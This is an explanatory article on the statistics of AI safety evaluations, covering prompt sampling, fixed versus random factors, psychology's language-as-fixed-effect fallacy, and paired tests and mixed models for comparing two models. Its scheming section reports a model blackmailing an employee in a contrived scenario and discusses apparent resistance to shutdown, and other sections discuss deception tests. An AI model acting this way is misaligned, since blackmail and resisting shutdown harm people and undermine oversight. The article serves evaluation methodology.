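# Generalizing AI safety evaluation results beyond the prompts that were tested

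## What a safety evaluation samples and what its conclusion claims

A safety evaluation of an AI system tests whether the system does something harmful or unwanted, such as helping a user build a weapon or lying to the person it works for. To test a language model, evaluators usually send it a set of prompts, collect the responses and count how many fail some standard. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists deployment criteria, marketing material, procurement guidelines and public policy among the places where people rely on results from fixed sets of prompts. It also argues that such sets are badly suited to showing how a deployed system will behave.

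Part of the difficulty is statistical. A deployed model receives prompts that no evaluator wrote, so treating a test result as information about the model means generalizing from tested prompts to untested ones. This may be reasonable, but it adds uncertainty, and the amount depends on what the evaluator sampled.

### The layers of one evaluation

In a hypothetical but typical case, an evaluator writes 20 scenarios that tempt a model to deceive. In one, the model plays a sales agent who knows the product has a defect. In another, it has missed a deadline and has to report to a manager. The evaluator runs each scenario 100 times on each of two AI models, A and B, which produces 2,000 responses per model. A judge marks every response as deceptive or honest.

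| Layer | What it is | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One underlying scenario, question or request, however the evaluator phrases it | 20 |
| Wording | One particular phrasing of an item | 1 per item |
| Template | An instruction, format or system prompt (standing orders that precede the conversation) shared by many items | 1 |
| Run | One generated response to one wording; runs differ because models choose their words partly at random | 100 per item and model |
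| Judge | The person, rule or language model that scores the responses | 1 |
| AI model | The thing under comparison | 2 |

As the last column shows, the evaluator has 100 runs of everything, but only one wording of each item, one template and one judge. The data therefore can't show how much the result would change with a different wording, template or judge. It could change a good deal. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions to a single judge model, and the rate at which it judged DeepSeek V3's responses harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure or framing moved the rate by as much as 20.1 percentage points.

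*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) expresses this layering as an equation in which a score is an overall average plus separate contributions from the AI model, the item, the judge, each combination of these, and the run. The combinations matter because a judge may score one model more harshly than others, or an item may make one model fail but not another. If each combination is run only once, the evaluator cannot separate the combination's contribution from the run's, and so cannot tell how noisy the test is.

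### Standard error, and which factor is random

A standard error measures how far an average would typically move if the study were repeated with a fresh sample. For n independent observations, it equals their standard deviation divided by √n. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, and over many repetitions of the study, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error beside every score.

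"Repeated the study" can mean two things. Suppose model A deceives in 60 of 100 runs on each of four scenarios and in 5 of 100 runs on each of the other sixteen. Its overall deception rate is 16% (320 of 2,000 runs).

If the evaluator repeats the study with the same 20 scenarios, only the runs change. The standard error is then about 0.7 percentage points and the interval goes from 14.7% to 17.3%. If the evaluator instead writes 20 new scenarios of the same kind, the new batch might contain one very tempting scenario, or seven. Now the relevant observations are the 20 scenario rates, whose standard deviation is about 22.6 points. Dividing by √20 gives a standard error of 5 points, and the interval goes from 6% to 26%. (With so few items the multiplier should really be about 2.1, which widens it a little further.)

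More runs do not close this gap. Miller splits the squared standard error into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the randomness of the answers:

SE² = (variance between items + average variance between runs ÷ K) ÷ n

where K is the number of runs per item and n the number of items. Raising K shrinks only the second term. In the example that term already makes up less than 2% of the total, so a thousand runs per scenario would leave the wider interval almost exactly where it is.

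Statisticians express the choice between the two calculations by calling a factor, or feature of a study, fixed or random. A factor is fixed if the conclusion is only about the values tested, and random if those values stand in for a larger population. In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) give the example of a psychologist who compares memory for word lists under different conditions. The conditions are fixed because the psychologist is interested in only those conditions, while the participants are random because the conclusion is meant to hold for other people. The words should also be random if the conclusion is meant to hold for other words.

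In the deception test, models A and B are fixed because the question is specifically about them. The runs are random in any sensible analysis. Whether the items are fixed or random depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude, and can't be determined from the scores.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017), a paper about brain imaging, illustrates the distinction with two possible titles for the same study. One title reports that a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". The other reports that it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the more interesting second title, but generalizing from six words to two parts of speech needs its own statistical support. Similarly, the deception test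 provides much stronger evidence for "Model A deceived in 16% of runs on these 20 scenarios" than for "Model A deceives in about 16% of runs in situations like these", which is a claim about a whole population of situations.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named the two quantities in AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed benchmark, which is a standard set of test items. Generalized accuracy is performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark. The same definitions work for a safety test if "accuracy" is replaced with "failure rate". Neither quantity is right for every evaluation. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, leaves the choice to evaluators and asks them to state it.

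Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they allow for the selection of the items. As NIST points out, two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. This would happen in the invented example if model B matched model A on the sixteen quiet scenarios but deceived in 10, 10, 40 and 80 of 100 runs on the four tempting ones, where A deceived in 60 each time. B's overall deception rate would be 11%, five points lower than A's. On these 20 scenarios, the interval for B's advantage runs from 3.3 to 6.7 points, so B is clearly better. For scenarios of this kind in general, the interval runs from about 2 points in A's favor to 12 in B's. It is this wide because the models differ on only four scenarios, and B did much better on two of them, somewhat better on one and worse on the other.

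The definition of generalized accuracy depends heavily on what counts as "similar." Miller asks the reader to imagine that the questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. An evaluator who invents 20 scenarios has not drawn them at random. At best, the wider interval then describes what would happen if the same person, with the same habits of mind, wrote 20 more. Writing more scenarios this way would not show how often the model will deceive its actual users.

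### Why the gap matters for safety

Ignoring all this often does little harm in a test with several thousand varied questions, because a large n makes both standard errors small. Safety tests of complicated behavior tend to have far fewer items, because each one takes work to write. *LH-Deception* (2025), which measures deception over long interactions, used 14 tasks and 20 trials per model, with a language model as the judge. *DecepEval* (2026) covers 28 professional scenarios. One exception is Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, which consisted of 2,300 sessions spread over roughly 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the company's documentation for the model Claude Mythos Preview. That is about two runs per scenario, which is nearly the reverse of the allocation in the invented test and a much better use of the runs for a claim about situations in general.

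A small set of scenarios is even more misleading when failures are rare. Suppose a third model produces no deception in its 2,000 responses. If those responses were independent trials, the result would rule out a failure rate above about 0.15% at the usual 95% confidence level. But they came from only 20 scenarios. If 14% of all such scenarios would provoke the model to deceive, a set of 20 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. The model could therefore still have a weakness that a user would run into quite soon.

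Failure rates that look negligible on a test can matter at scale. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, work through a copyright case in which GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the time. They assume a medium-sized platform with 3.6 million queries a year, of which about 1% are relevant attempts to get around the model's safeguards. That implies about 200 failures a year. After allowing for how seldom infringement leads to a lawsuit, they estimate an expected liability on the order of $10,000 a year. They offer this as a rough illustration, and every factor is debatable, including the failure rate, which comes from one benchmark's prompts.

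Developers also rely heavily on comparisons when they judge a new model. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior, and better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. For Opus 5, Anthropic started from its earlier finding that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, meaning risk from the model's own unwanted behavior. It found no new concerning properties in Opus 5 and again rated that risk as very low. Miller writes that a score usually has no inherent meaning except in relation to other models' scores, which seems too strong for safety, where a failure rate can be alarming by itself. A judgment that a new model is no worse than the last one requires the difference between them to hold beyond the tested items, and the example of A and B shows that a difference can easily be well established on those items but doubtful on others.

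### How often evaluators state any uncertainty

Most papers that introduce benchmarks for language models do not use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The broadest count comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 445 such papers, selected from 46,114 published at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts coded the papers' definitions, tasks, scoring and claims, and found that only 16.0% used these estimates or tests.

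Like Miller, Bean and colleagues treat the items in any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Few benchmark authors choose items at random. Random sampling played some part in 17.1% of the benchmarks and was the only method in 7.0%. The most common source of items, at 43.3%, was the benchmark authors themselves.

Two cautions apply to the 16% figure. First, the review covers conference papers, so it leaves out tests that companies develop and release without formal peer review, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks dealt with alignment; most measured capabilities such as reasoning or writing code. Second, 16% is a generous count for the present purpose, because an error bar may not account for the choice of problems. In the review's example, a set of grade-school mathematics problems called GSM8K, the reported standard deviations capture only the variation between runs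 on the same problems.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on the proportion of responses that pass or fail, typically reported as a single number with no confidence interval. About 89% used a fixed dataset. Uncertainty was acknowledged in 94%, usually in a disclaimer, so benchmark developers evidently know about the problem but seldom quantify it. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends. In fairness testing, *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) found that 21 of 28 reports of results gave point estimates with no measure of variability.

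### Rival views of what to do

Researchers who accept these points still disagree about the remedy. Some treat the prompts as a sample and hold that the analysis must include the uncertainty this sampling adds. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) reports that psychologists seldom did this with their own test materials. Defenders of fixed test sets answer that comparisons on identical items are precise and repeatable, and they prefer a modest claim about a known list to a broad claim about a population nobody can define. Evaluators who write deliberately hard prompts are looking for failures that a representative sample would probably miss, and they consider a single serious failure informative however rare it is. Others would take prompts from real use, in line with what psychologists call representative design. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating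 Deployment* (2026) replays the openings of real, de-identified conversations from earlier deployments, has the new model write the next response, and compares the predicted rate of misbehavior with what users later encounter.

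## The case for treating prompts as a sample: the argument from psychology

Psychologists met the same problem decades earlier, with words in place of prompts. Language experiments gave a list of words to a group of people, but their statistical tests accounted only for differences between people, not between words. The psycholinguist Edmund Coleman objected in 1964 that many such studies "have little scientific point" if their conclusions apply only to the words used (quoted in Westfall et al.). Herbert Clark developed the objection in 1973 and named the mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

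### Opposite results from the same method

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman. Suppose people are equally good with nouns and verbs at a task such as spelling. Experimenter A thinks nouns are easier, picks some nouns and verbs at random, and finds that participants do significantly better on the nouns. Experimenter B thinks verbs are easier, picks other words at random, and finds that participants do significantly better on the verbs. Either experimenter could replicate their result with new participants and the same words.

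This happens because some words are harder to spell than others. If A's verbs happen to include "acquiesce", nearly every participant will struggle with it. The standard test is based on how consistent a difference is from person to person, so this shared difficulty counts as evidence about verbs. Recruiting more participants makes the problem worse, because the standard error shrinks while the chance differences between the word lists stay the same size. Both experimenters properly selected their words at random, but they left the variation between words out of their calculation of uncertainty.

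### Why two separate tests do not settle it

An obvious fix is to analyze the data twice. The first analysis averages over the words and tests whether the effect holds across participants, giving the statistic F1. The second averages over the participants and tests whether the effect holds across words, giving F2. (With two conditions, F is the difference between them divided by its standard error, all squared.) For a long time, many psychologists accepted a result that was significant in both analyses.

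This still understates the uncertainty. Suppose people read a set of nouns 24 milliseconds faster than a set of verbs, with a standard error of 10 milliseconds from the choice of participants and another 10 from the choice of words. Using either error alone, the difference is 2.4 standard errors, and about 2 is enough for significance at the usual 5% level. But a new study would have both new participants and new words, so both errors apply. Together they come to about 14 milliseconds (the square root of 10² + 10²), which makes the difference only 1.7 standard errors and no longer significant.

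Clark proposed a statistic called F′, which accounts for both sources of variation in a single test. F′ was laborious to compute, so Clark also proposed min F′, a lower bound calculated from the two ordinary results as F1 × F2 ÷ (F1 + F2). In the reading example, F1 and F2 are both 5.76, so min F′ is 2.88, below the value of about 4 needed for significance. Schuurman (2011), in slides for a university seminar, gives an example that was significant by participants and nearly significant by items. Its min F′ had a p-value of 0.195, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about one time in five.

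Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to estimate how often each of the four statistics would be significant when no effect existed. In extreme cases, the false-positive rates of F1 and F2 were at least ten times the intended rate, which at the 5% level would mean a false positive in at least half of such studies. Requiring both F1 and F2 to be significant still left the rate above the intended level.

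The simulations also showed that F′ and min F′ were very conservative, meaning too likely to miss real effects, when the items differed little from one another or when participants all responded to the treatment in much the same way. Min F′ has this problem because F1 and F2 both include the leftover noise of individual trials, so combining them counts that noise twice. If there is no other variation, min F′ comes out at about half its proper value. Forster and Dickinson suggested testing for item variation first and choosing the statistic accordingly. The mixed models that later replaced these statistics estimate the item variation from the data, which largely removes this problem. When Westfall and colleagues simulated brain-imaging studies in which the stimuli made no difference at all, their mixed model weakened the measured effect by about 18% with 16 stimuli and hardly at all with 32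 or 64.

### One stimulus per category

Some experiments use only one item for each category, so they can't estimate how much results vary between items. Wells and Windschitl argued in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999) that such a study has a functional sample size of one, however many participants it has. For example, if a researcher sends one man and one woman to ask strangers for directions, any difference in how the strangers respond could be due to height, accent or manner rather than gender.

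Wells and Windschitl argue that using a single example to represent a category threatens construct validity, the assurance that a study measures or manipulates what it is supposed to. They see this as a more basic problem than whether a result will generalize. Their example is a hypothetical study of whether people with polysyllabic names seem more intelligent, which compares reactions to the same essay when it is attributed to "Fred" and to "Mirajoul". Nobody would accept this as a test of syllables, but they think the flaw is harder to notice when the categories are familiar, like gender, race or age, because people tend to overlook the differences within such groups.

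Studies disagreed about whether jurors find child witnesses more or less credible than adults, and most had used a single child and a single adult reading from a script. Wells and two colleagues then used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, with seven mock jurors rating each witness. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between groups, and a randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. This suggests that the earlier findings had mostly reflected which child and which adult each study used.

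Wells and Windschitl also tested whether psychologists notice the problem. They e-mailed psychology students and faculty a description of the directions study and asked how valid its conclusion about gender was. In one version the people asking for directions were "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", and in the other they were Frank Miller and Judy Tendore. The 226 respondents, 48 of them faculty, were insensitive to the flaw except when the description made it rather obvious.

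They exempt studies in which the same stimulus appears in every condition. If participants judge one face in two different ways, the face can't explain the difference between the judgments, although the result might not hold for other faces. Likewise, when two models answer the same prompt, the prompt can't explain the difference between their answers. But if an evaluator runs one sales scenario and one medical scenario on a single model, and the model deceives far more often in the sales scenario, the evaluator learns that these two scenarios differ but learns almost nothing about sales and medicine in general.

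### How much the omission can matter

Judd, Westfall and Kenny revived the argument in 2012 with *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*. They proposed mixed models that treat both participants and stimuli as samples, and applied them to well-known data sets from social psychology. Westfall and colleagues cite this work, among other studies, for the finding that analyses that ignore stimulus sampling often have false-positive rates above 50% under realistic conditions. In their later review, Judd and colleagues point out that a trial comparing two treatments for depression samples therapists as well as patients, so an analysis that ignores the therapists may mistake differences in their skill for an effect of treatment. They think many failures to replicate psychological results probably come from ignoring such sources of variation.

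One of the reanalyzed data sets came from a study using the "shooter task", a simple video game in which the player sees a Black or white man holding either a gun or a harmless object and must quickly decide whether to shoot. Bambi's *Bayesian Workflow (Police Officer's Dilemma)*, a tutorial for a statistical software package, analyzes data from this task with 36 participants and photographs of 50 men. Participants were especially quick to respond to armed Black men and especially slow to respond to unarmed Black men. When the analysis treats only participants as a sample, the estimate of this effect is 0.024, with a 94% interval from 0.016 to 0.032. When it treats the photographs as a sample too, the estimate stays at 0.024 but the interval is about three times as wide, from 0.001 to 0.050. The tutorial's plausible explanation is that each man held a different harmless object, and a bright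 red can of Coca-Cola is harder to mistake for a gun than a black phone.

Westfall and colleagues varied the numbers of participants and stimuli in simulations and found that the size of the distortion depends on the design. With moderate differences between stimuli, the proper analysis reduced the standardized effect by an average of 17% for 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% for 64 participants and 16 stimuli. A study with many observations of few stimuli therefore overstates its evidence most. The invented deception test, with 100 runs of each of 20 scenarios, has roughly that design.

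### Yarkoni's general version

In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni extends the argument from stimuli to everything else about a study. Psychologists usually state their hypotheses in words and test them with statistics, and Yarkoni argues that the two often refer to different things. The claim "cleanliness reduces the severity of moral judgments" covers a wide range of possible experiments, but the statistical model used to test it may generalize only to new participants who see the same words and read the same six moral dilemmas. A significant result then supports a much narrower claim than the one in the paper's title.

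Yarkoni also offers the practical rule that a factor is random, rather than fixed, if it could change without altering the research question. Most readers would see replacing the deception test's 20 scenarios with 20 similar ones as only repeating the study, so the scenarios are a random factor. The template and the judge are also random factors, unless the evaluator is interested in those particular ones.

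A standard analysis that treats only participants as a sample assumes that every other factor that could be sampled has exactly zero effect. Better statistics can't fully correct this assumption, because most of these factors never vary within a study.

Yarkoni's main example had this problem. In 1990, two psychologists reported that people who watched a video of a crime and then described the criminal's face were later worse at picking the criminal out of a lineup, an effect known as "verbal overshadowing". In 2014, researchers at 31 sites repeated the experiment with more than 2,000 participants and concluded that the effect was robust. Like the original study, the replication used one video, one criminal and one set of alternative faces. Yarkoni accepts that describing this face made it harder to recognize, but holds that the result gives essentially no support to general claims about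 faces or memory.

To show how much depends on the missing variation, Yarkoni reanalyzed the replication data with an added term for the effect of the stimulus. The data couldn't determine the variance of this term, so Yarkoni tried different values. With a variance of zero, the conventional assumption, the interval around the estimated effect excluded zero. At 0.05, which is less than the estimated variance between sites (0.075), the interval included zero. At 0.5, a value intended to cover differences in instructions and procedure as well, it ran from −0.8 to 0.91, almost the whole range of possible effects.

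Yarkoni matches the last figure to the variance left over between individual answers, but answers that are either right or wrong can't have a variance above 0.25, so these numbers look more like standard deviations. If so, the smaller assumption is modest, since another video would typically shift the effect by about five percentage points. The last figure would imply typical shifts of fifty points, which is hard to believe, but the argument doesn't need it because the smaller assumption is enough to put the general claim in doubt.

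The example also doesn't show that verbal overshadowing is unreal. *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy*, which presents a computer model of the effect, likewise describes single-trial tests as noisy because items differ, and it cites several multiple-trial studies that replicated well. Those studies provide the kind of evidence that Yarkoni found missing.

Yarkoni's draft claimed that "most" inferential tests in psychology fail to match the claims they are used to support. The published version, *The generalizability crisis* (2020), replaces "most" with "many applications". It drew 38 published commentaries, at least one of which denied that there was a crisis. Some of the paper's advice is easy to follow in any field, such as writing titles no broader than the evidence and stating the limits within which researchers expect a finding to hold. Other suggestions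 are more drastic, including that psychologists who can't meet the statistical standard should describe their results without inferential statistics, or change careers.

### The argument reaches language models

Ball and colleagues studied Clark's fallacy directly in AI. They gave GPT-4 simple tasks with definite answers, including counting, sorting and multiplication, and ran most versions 500 times, for about 37,000 responses in all. In the counting task, GPT-4 saw a list that repeated two words and had to say how often one of them appeared. Every trial used a new random list, so the lists were a proper sample. The researchers then changed details that did not affect the logic of the task, such as putting the list before the question instead of after it.

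| List length | Question first | List first | Question first, "airedale" and "aspidistra" for "mango" and "peach" | Question first, "mango" about 70% of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 91.2% | 70.2% |
| 15 | 61.2% | 88.6% | 53.6% | 31.8% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% | 29.6% | 30.8% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 43.6% | 7.4% | 19.0% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 21.0% | 7.6% | 17.6% |

For the score of 89.0% correct, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 2.7 points. But moving the list to the front raised the score by 7.6 points, and by 27 points when the list had 15 words. Ball and colleagues conclude that the usual margin is only a lower bound, because it accounts for the choice of lists but not the choice of wording.

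Accuracy also did not change in a consistent direction. Making "mango" more common lowered accuracy on short lists and raised it on long ones. When the researchers attached a person's name to each number in a list of 11, accuracy at sorting fell from about 95% to 52%, while accuracy at finding the median rose from 68% to 90%. An evaluator could hardly have predicted this from experience with people. Ball and colleagues consider human intuition a very unreliable guide to which changes a language model will ignore.

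The figures show that a precise-looking score can depend heavily on a detail its reader would never think to ask about. They are weak evidence of how well current models count, and no evidence about safety. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the prompts did not ask it to reason step by step. Ball and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have chosen tasks that are particularly hard for this type of model.

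More recent work estimates how much each source contributes to the variation. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, cite the fixed-effect fallacy as a reason not to judge a prompt by a single response. They gave 12 models 10 prompts asking for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with 100 runs of each combination. For the originality of the ideas, the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variation, the prompt for 36%, pairings of model and prompt for 12%, and differences between runs for 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for only 4%, so the prompt's share depends strongly on what the evaluator measures. Five of the prompts used strategies such as assigning the model a creative persona, so the 36% figure is a poor guide to the effect of rewording a prompt without changing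 its meaning. All ten prompts were also about a plastic bottle, so the study has a sample of one item by Wells and Windschitl's standard.

### Scheming and the apes

The closest counterpart to Yarkoni's critique in safety research came from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examined studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend, and compared them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers collected such feats without working out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs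 they hoped to see.

Summerfield and colleagues find that many scheming studies rely on anecdotes, lack hypotheses and control conditions, have a weak theoretical basis, and describe their findings in exaggerated terms. Their criticism of the scenarios bears on generalization. In one well-known experiment by Anthropic, a model playing a company's assistant blackmailed an employee after learning of the employee's affair. According to the published supplementary material, the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the model's goal and put strong pressure on the model. The result shows that the model can blackmail someone, but Summerfield and colleagues argue that it reveals relatively little about how often the model would do so elsewhere, because nobody knows whether the behavior would occur in a less contrived setting.

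Summerfield and colleagues also question what the scenarios measure, much as Wells and Windschitl did with Fred and Mirajoul. A model told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down may waver between the two, and a reader may mistake this for resistance to human control. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another is better, might waver in the same way without alarming anyone. Testing the same conflict with several cover stories would help separate the effect of the conflict from the effect of the story. Summerfield and colleagues recommend measuring how common harmful behavior is across models and scenarios rather than inventing more eye-catching cases.

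Their argument overlaps with Clark's but also concerns bias. Clark's experimenters drew words fairly and were misled by chance, which a wider interval can account for. Someone who designs a scenario to produce blackmail introduces a bias, and 50 more scenarios written for the same purpose would repeat it and produce a narrow interval around the wrong number. Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the objection that one striking case is enough when the worst case is what matters. They grant that anecdotes can point to a risk, but answer that its extent remains unknown until someone measures how reliably the behavior recurs.

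### Where the analogy holds and where it strains

The experimenters Clark discussed wanted to generalize over both people and words. When we compare models A and B, the models are fixed, so we only need to generalize over prompts. A conclusion about "language models" in general would also require generalizing over models, because A and B are only two examples of a large and changing class.

In a test of one model, the nearest equivalent of participants is the model's runs. An evaluator can rerun a model thousands of times, whereas a person tires after an hour. Evaluators can therefore easily end up with the design that Westfall and colleagues found most misleading, which has many observations of few stimuli. Yarkoni points out that, in theory, the false-positive rate approaches 100% as the number of participants becomes very large, if the stimuli are very few and differ a lot. Huge numbers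 of runs on a handful of prompts come close to that situation.

The remedy is also easier to apply to models than it is in psychology, because model runs cost little. People remember a crime video they have already watched, so a psychologist who wants to compare two conditions on one video needs separate groups of people. A model normally starts each run with no memory of the last one, so the evaluator can give it hundreds of scenarios in every condition, limited mainly by the work of writing and scoring them. A separate and serious objection is that the scenarios people write may not be close enough to a random sample.

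The example of nouns and verbs applies directly when an evaluator compares kinds of prompt, such as sales and medical scenarios. The two groups contain different items, so a scenario that is unusually likely to elicit unsafe behavior shifts the result. The example applies less well when two models answer the same items, because a scenario that increases unsafe behavior equally in both cancels out of the difference between them. That leaves model-by-item variation, the extent to which an item affects one model more than the other.

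That remainder can still be large, and it can come from wording as well as from items. Ball and colleagues repeated their counting task on three weaker models. On lists of 15 words, when the question came first, one of them scored 61.8%, about the same as GPT-4's 61.2%. When the list came first, that model scored 55.6% and GPT-4 scored 88.6%.

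## How to analyze a comparison between two AI models with a mixed model

The uncertainty in comparing two AI models on the same items depends largely on model-by-item variation. For the simplest design, an evaluator can calculate that uncertainty in a spreadsheet. A mixed model, a regression with both fixed and random factors, gives nearly the same answer for that design and also works for designs that the spreadsheet calculation doesn't cover.

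### Deriving the standard error

Suppose an evaluator runs models A and B on the same S items, with R runs of each model per item. Each model has a true failure rate p on each item, which is the share of its runs that would fail if the evaluator could repeat the item forever.

With R runs per item, a model's observed rate on an item differs from its true rate p by a random error with variance p(1 − p)/R. The difference between A's and B's observed rates contains two of these errors. Together they add an average variance of 2w/R, where w is the mean of p(1 − p) over all items and both models.

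The true difference between the models also changes from item to item. Let v be its variance across the population of items. The observed difference on a randomly drawn item then has variance v + 2w/R. Averaging over S independently drawn items divides this by S, so if D is the mean difference in failure rate,

Var(D) = v/S + 2w/(SR)

and the standard error is the square root. The formula that Miller gave in 2024 for comparing two models is the same apart from notation. Miller drew heavily on older work on the design of experiments, so the contribution was to bring these methods to AI evaluation rather than to invent them.

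Suppose an invented test is the same size as the deception test, with 20 items and 100 runs per item on each model. A fails in 33% of its runs and B in 27%, so the observed difference is 6 percentage points and the average failure rate is 30%. Suppose also that v is 0.04 and w is 0.15. The variance v corresponds to a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so B would probably fail more often than A on about a third of the items, even though A fails more often on average.

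The first term of the formula is 0.04/20 = 0.002 and the second is 0.30/2,000 = 0.00015. Their sum is 0.00215, so the standard error is the square root of that, 0.046, or 4.6 points. The observed difference is 1.3 standard errors from zero. The 95% interval, using the multiplier of 2.1 for 20 items, runs from about −4 to +16 points, so we can't tell from this test which model is safer on items of this kind.

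### What pooling the runs does

An evaluator might instead pool the runs and treat each model's 2,000 responses as independent observations. The textbook formula for comparing two proportions gives a standard error of √(2 × 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 2,000), or just under 1.5 points. The same 6-point difference is 4.1 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than one time in 10,000. Miller warns against this calculation because several answers to the same question are not independent.

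Suppose that A and B fail equally often across the whole population of items. The evaluator's random choice of 20 items would still typically move the observed difference 4.6 points away from zero, in either direction. The pooled test treats any difference above 2.8 points as significant, so the evaluator would report a difference that doesn't exist about 54% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

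The evaluator can fix this by subtracting B's failure rate from A's for each item, which leaves 20 numbers. The standard error is the standard deviation of those numbers divided by √20. In the example, the standard deviation would be about 20.7 points, which gives a standard error of 4.6 again. The evaluator doesn't need to know v or w, because the spread of the observed differences already reflects both. This is a paired t-test with the item as the unit of analysis. Judd and colleagues show that the paired t-test is a special case of the mixed model, so a more elaborate analysis adds little when every item has the same number of runs on both models.

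Pairing also makes the comparison more precise than two separate error bars would suggest. In the example, each model's own score has a standard error of about 5.5 points. The standard error of the difference is 7.8 points if the models are treated as having answered different items, but 4.6 in the paired test. The gain comes from the correlation between the models' failure rates across items, which is about two thirds here. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends that technical reports include the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation. Readers can't work out the paired result from only the two scores and their separate error bars.

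### The ceiling on power

As with a single model's score, more runs shrink only the second term of the formula. The table gives the standard error of the difference, in percentage points, for the same v and w.

| Runs per item and model | 20 items | 48 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

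With 20 items, no number of runs brings the error below 4.5 points. Getting it down to 3 points takes about 48 items.

This limits statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference. If A truly fails 6 points more often than B, the test with 20 items and 100 runs would find a significant difference a little less than one time in four. Unlimited runs would raise that only to about one in four. According to Miller's sample-size formula, to reach the conventional 80% power with 100 runs per item, the evaluator needs about 94 items to detect a 6-point difference and about 375 to detect a 3-point difference.

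In psychology experiments, the number of stimuli limits statistical power in the same way, however many participants take part. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments*, developed new power calculations because the conventional ones assumed that stimuli add no random variation. In their later review, Judd and colleagues call the limit surprising, since many researchers assume that enough participants will eventually make any study adequate. They calculate the power to detect a medium-sized effect in a study where each condition has its own stimuli. With 8 stimuli in all, and 30% of the variation due to them, power cannot exceed about 20%, even with thousands of participants. They also cite a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 stimuli.

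Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, reduces w. At temperature zero the runs hardly differ, so w almost disappears. Miller advises against this unless the low temperature is itself of interest. If a model fails on an item 60% of the time at the normal setting, it may fail every time at temperature zero, and an item with a 40% failure rate may never fail. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, this triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance removed from w, which extra runs could have reduced, is now variance between items, which they can't reduce. Lowering the temperature also changes the behavior under study, since users will normally use the model at its usual temperature.

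### The logistic mixed model

The paired test begins to struggle when some items have more runs than others, when the evaluator wants to compare many models at once, or when judges and templates vary along with the items. A logistic mixed model can take all of this into account. It works with individual runs, each of which either fails or doesn't, and describes the probability of failure through its logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds. For item i and model j,

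logit(pᵢⱼ) = β₀ + β₁xⱼ + aᵢ + bᵢxⱼ

where xⱼ is −½ for model A and +½ for model B. The fixed part consists of β₀, which sets the overall failure rate, and β₁, the average difference between the models. The random item intercept aᵢ describes how much more or less often than average both models fail on item i. The last part is the model-by-item term. Its coefficient bᵢ, which statisticians call a random slope, describes how far the difference between the models on item i departs from β₁.

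The analysis assumes that the a's and b's come from normal distributions centered on zero and estimates how widely each is spread, so the uncertainty it reports for β₁ includes the luck of the draw. In lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R, the whole model takes one line:

`glmer(fail ~ model + (1 + model | item), family = binomial)`

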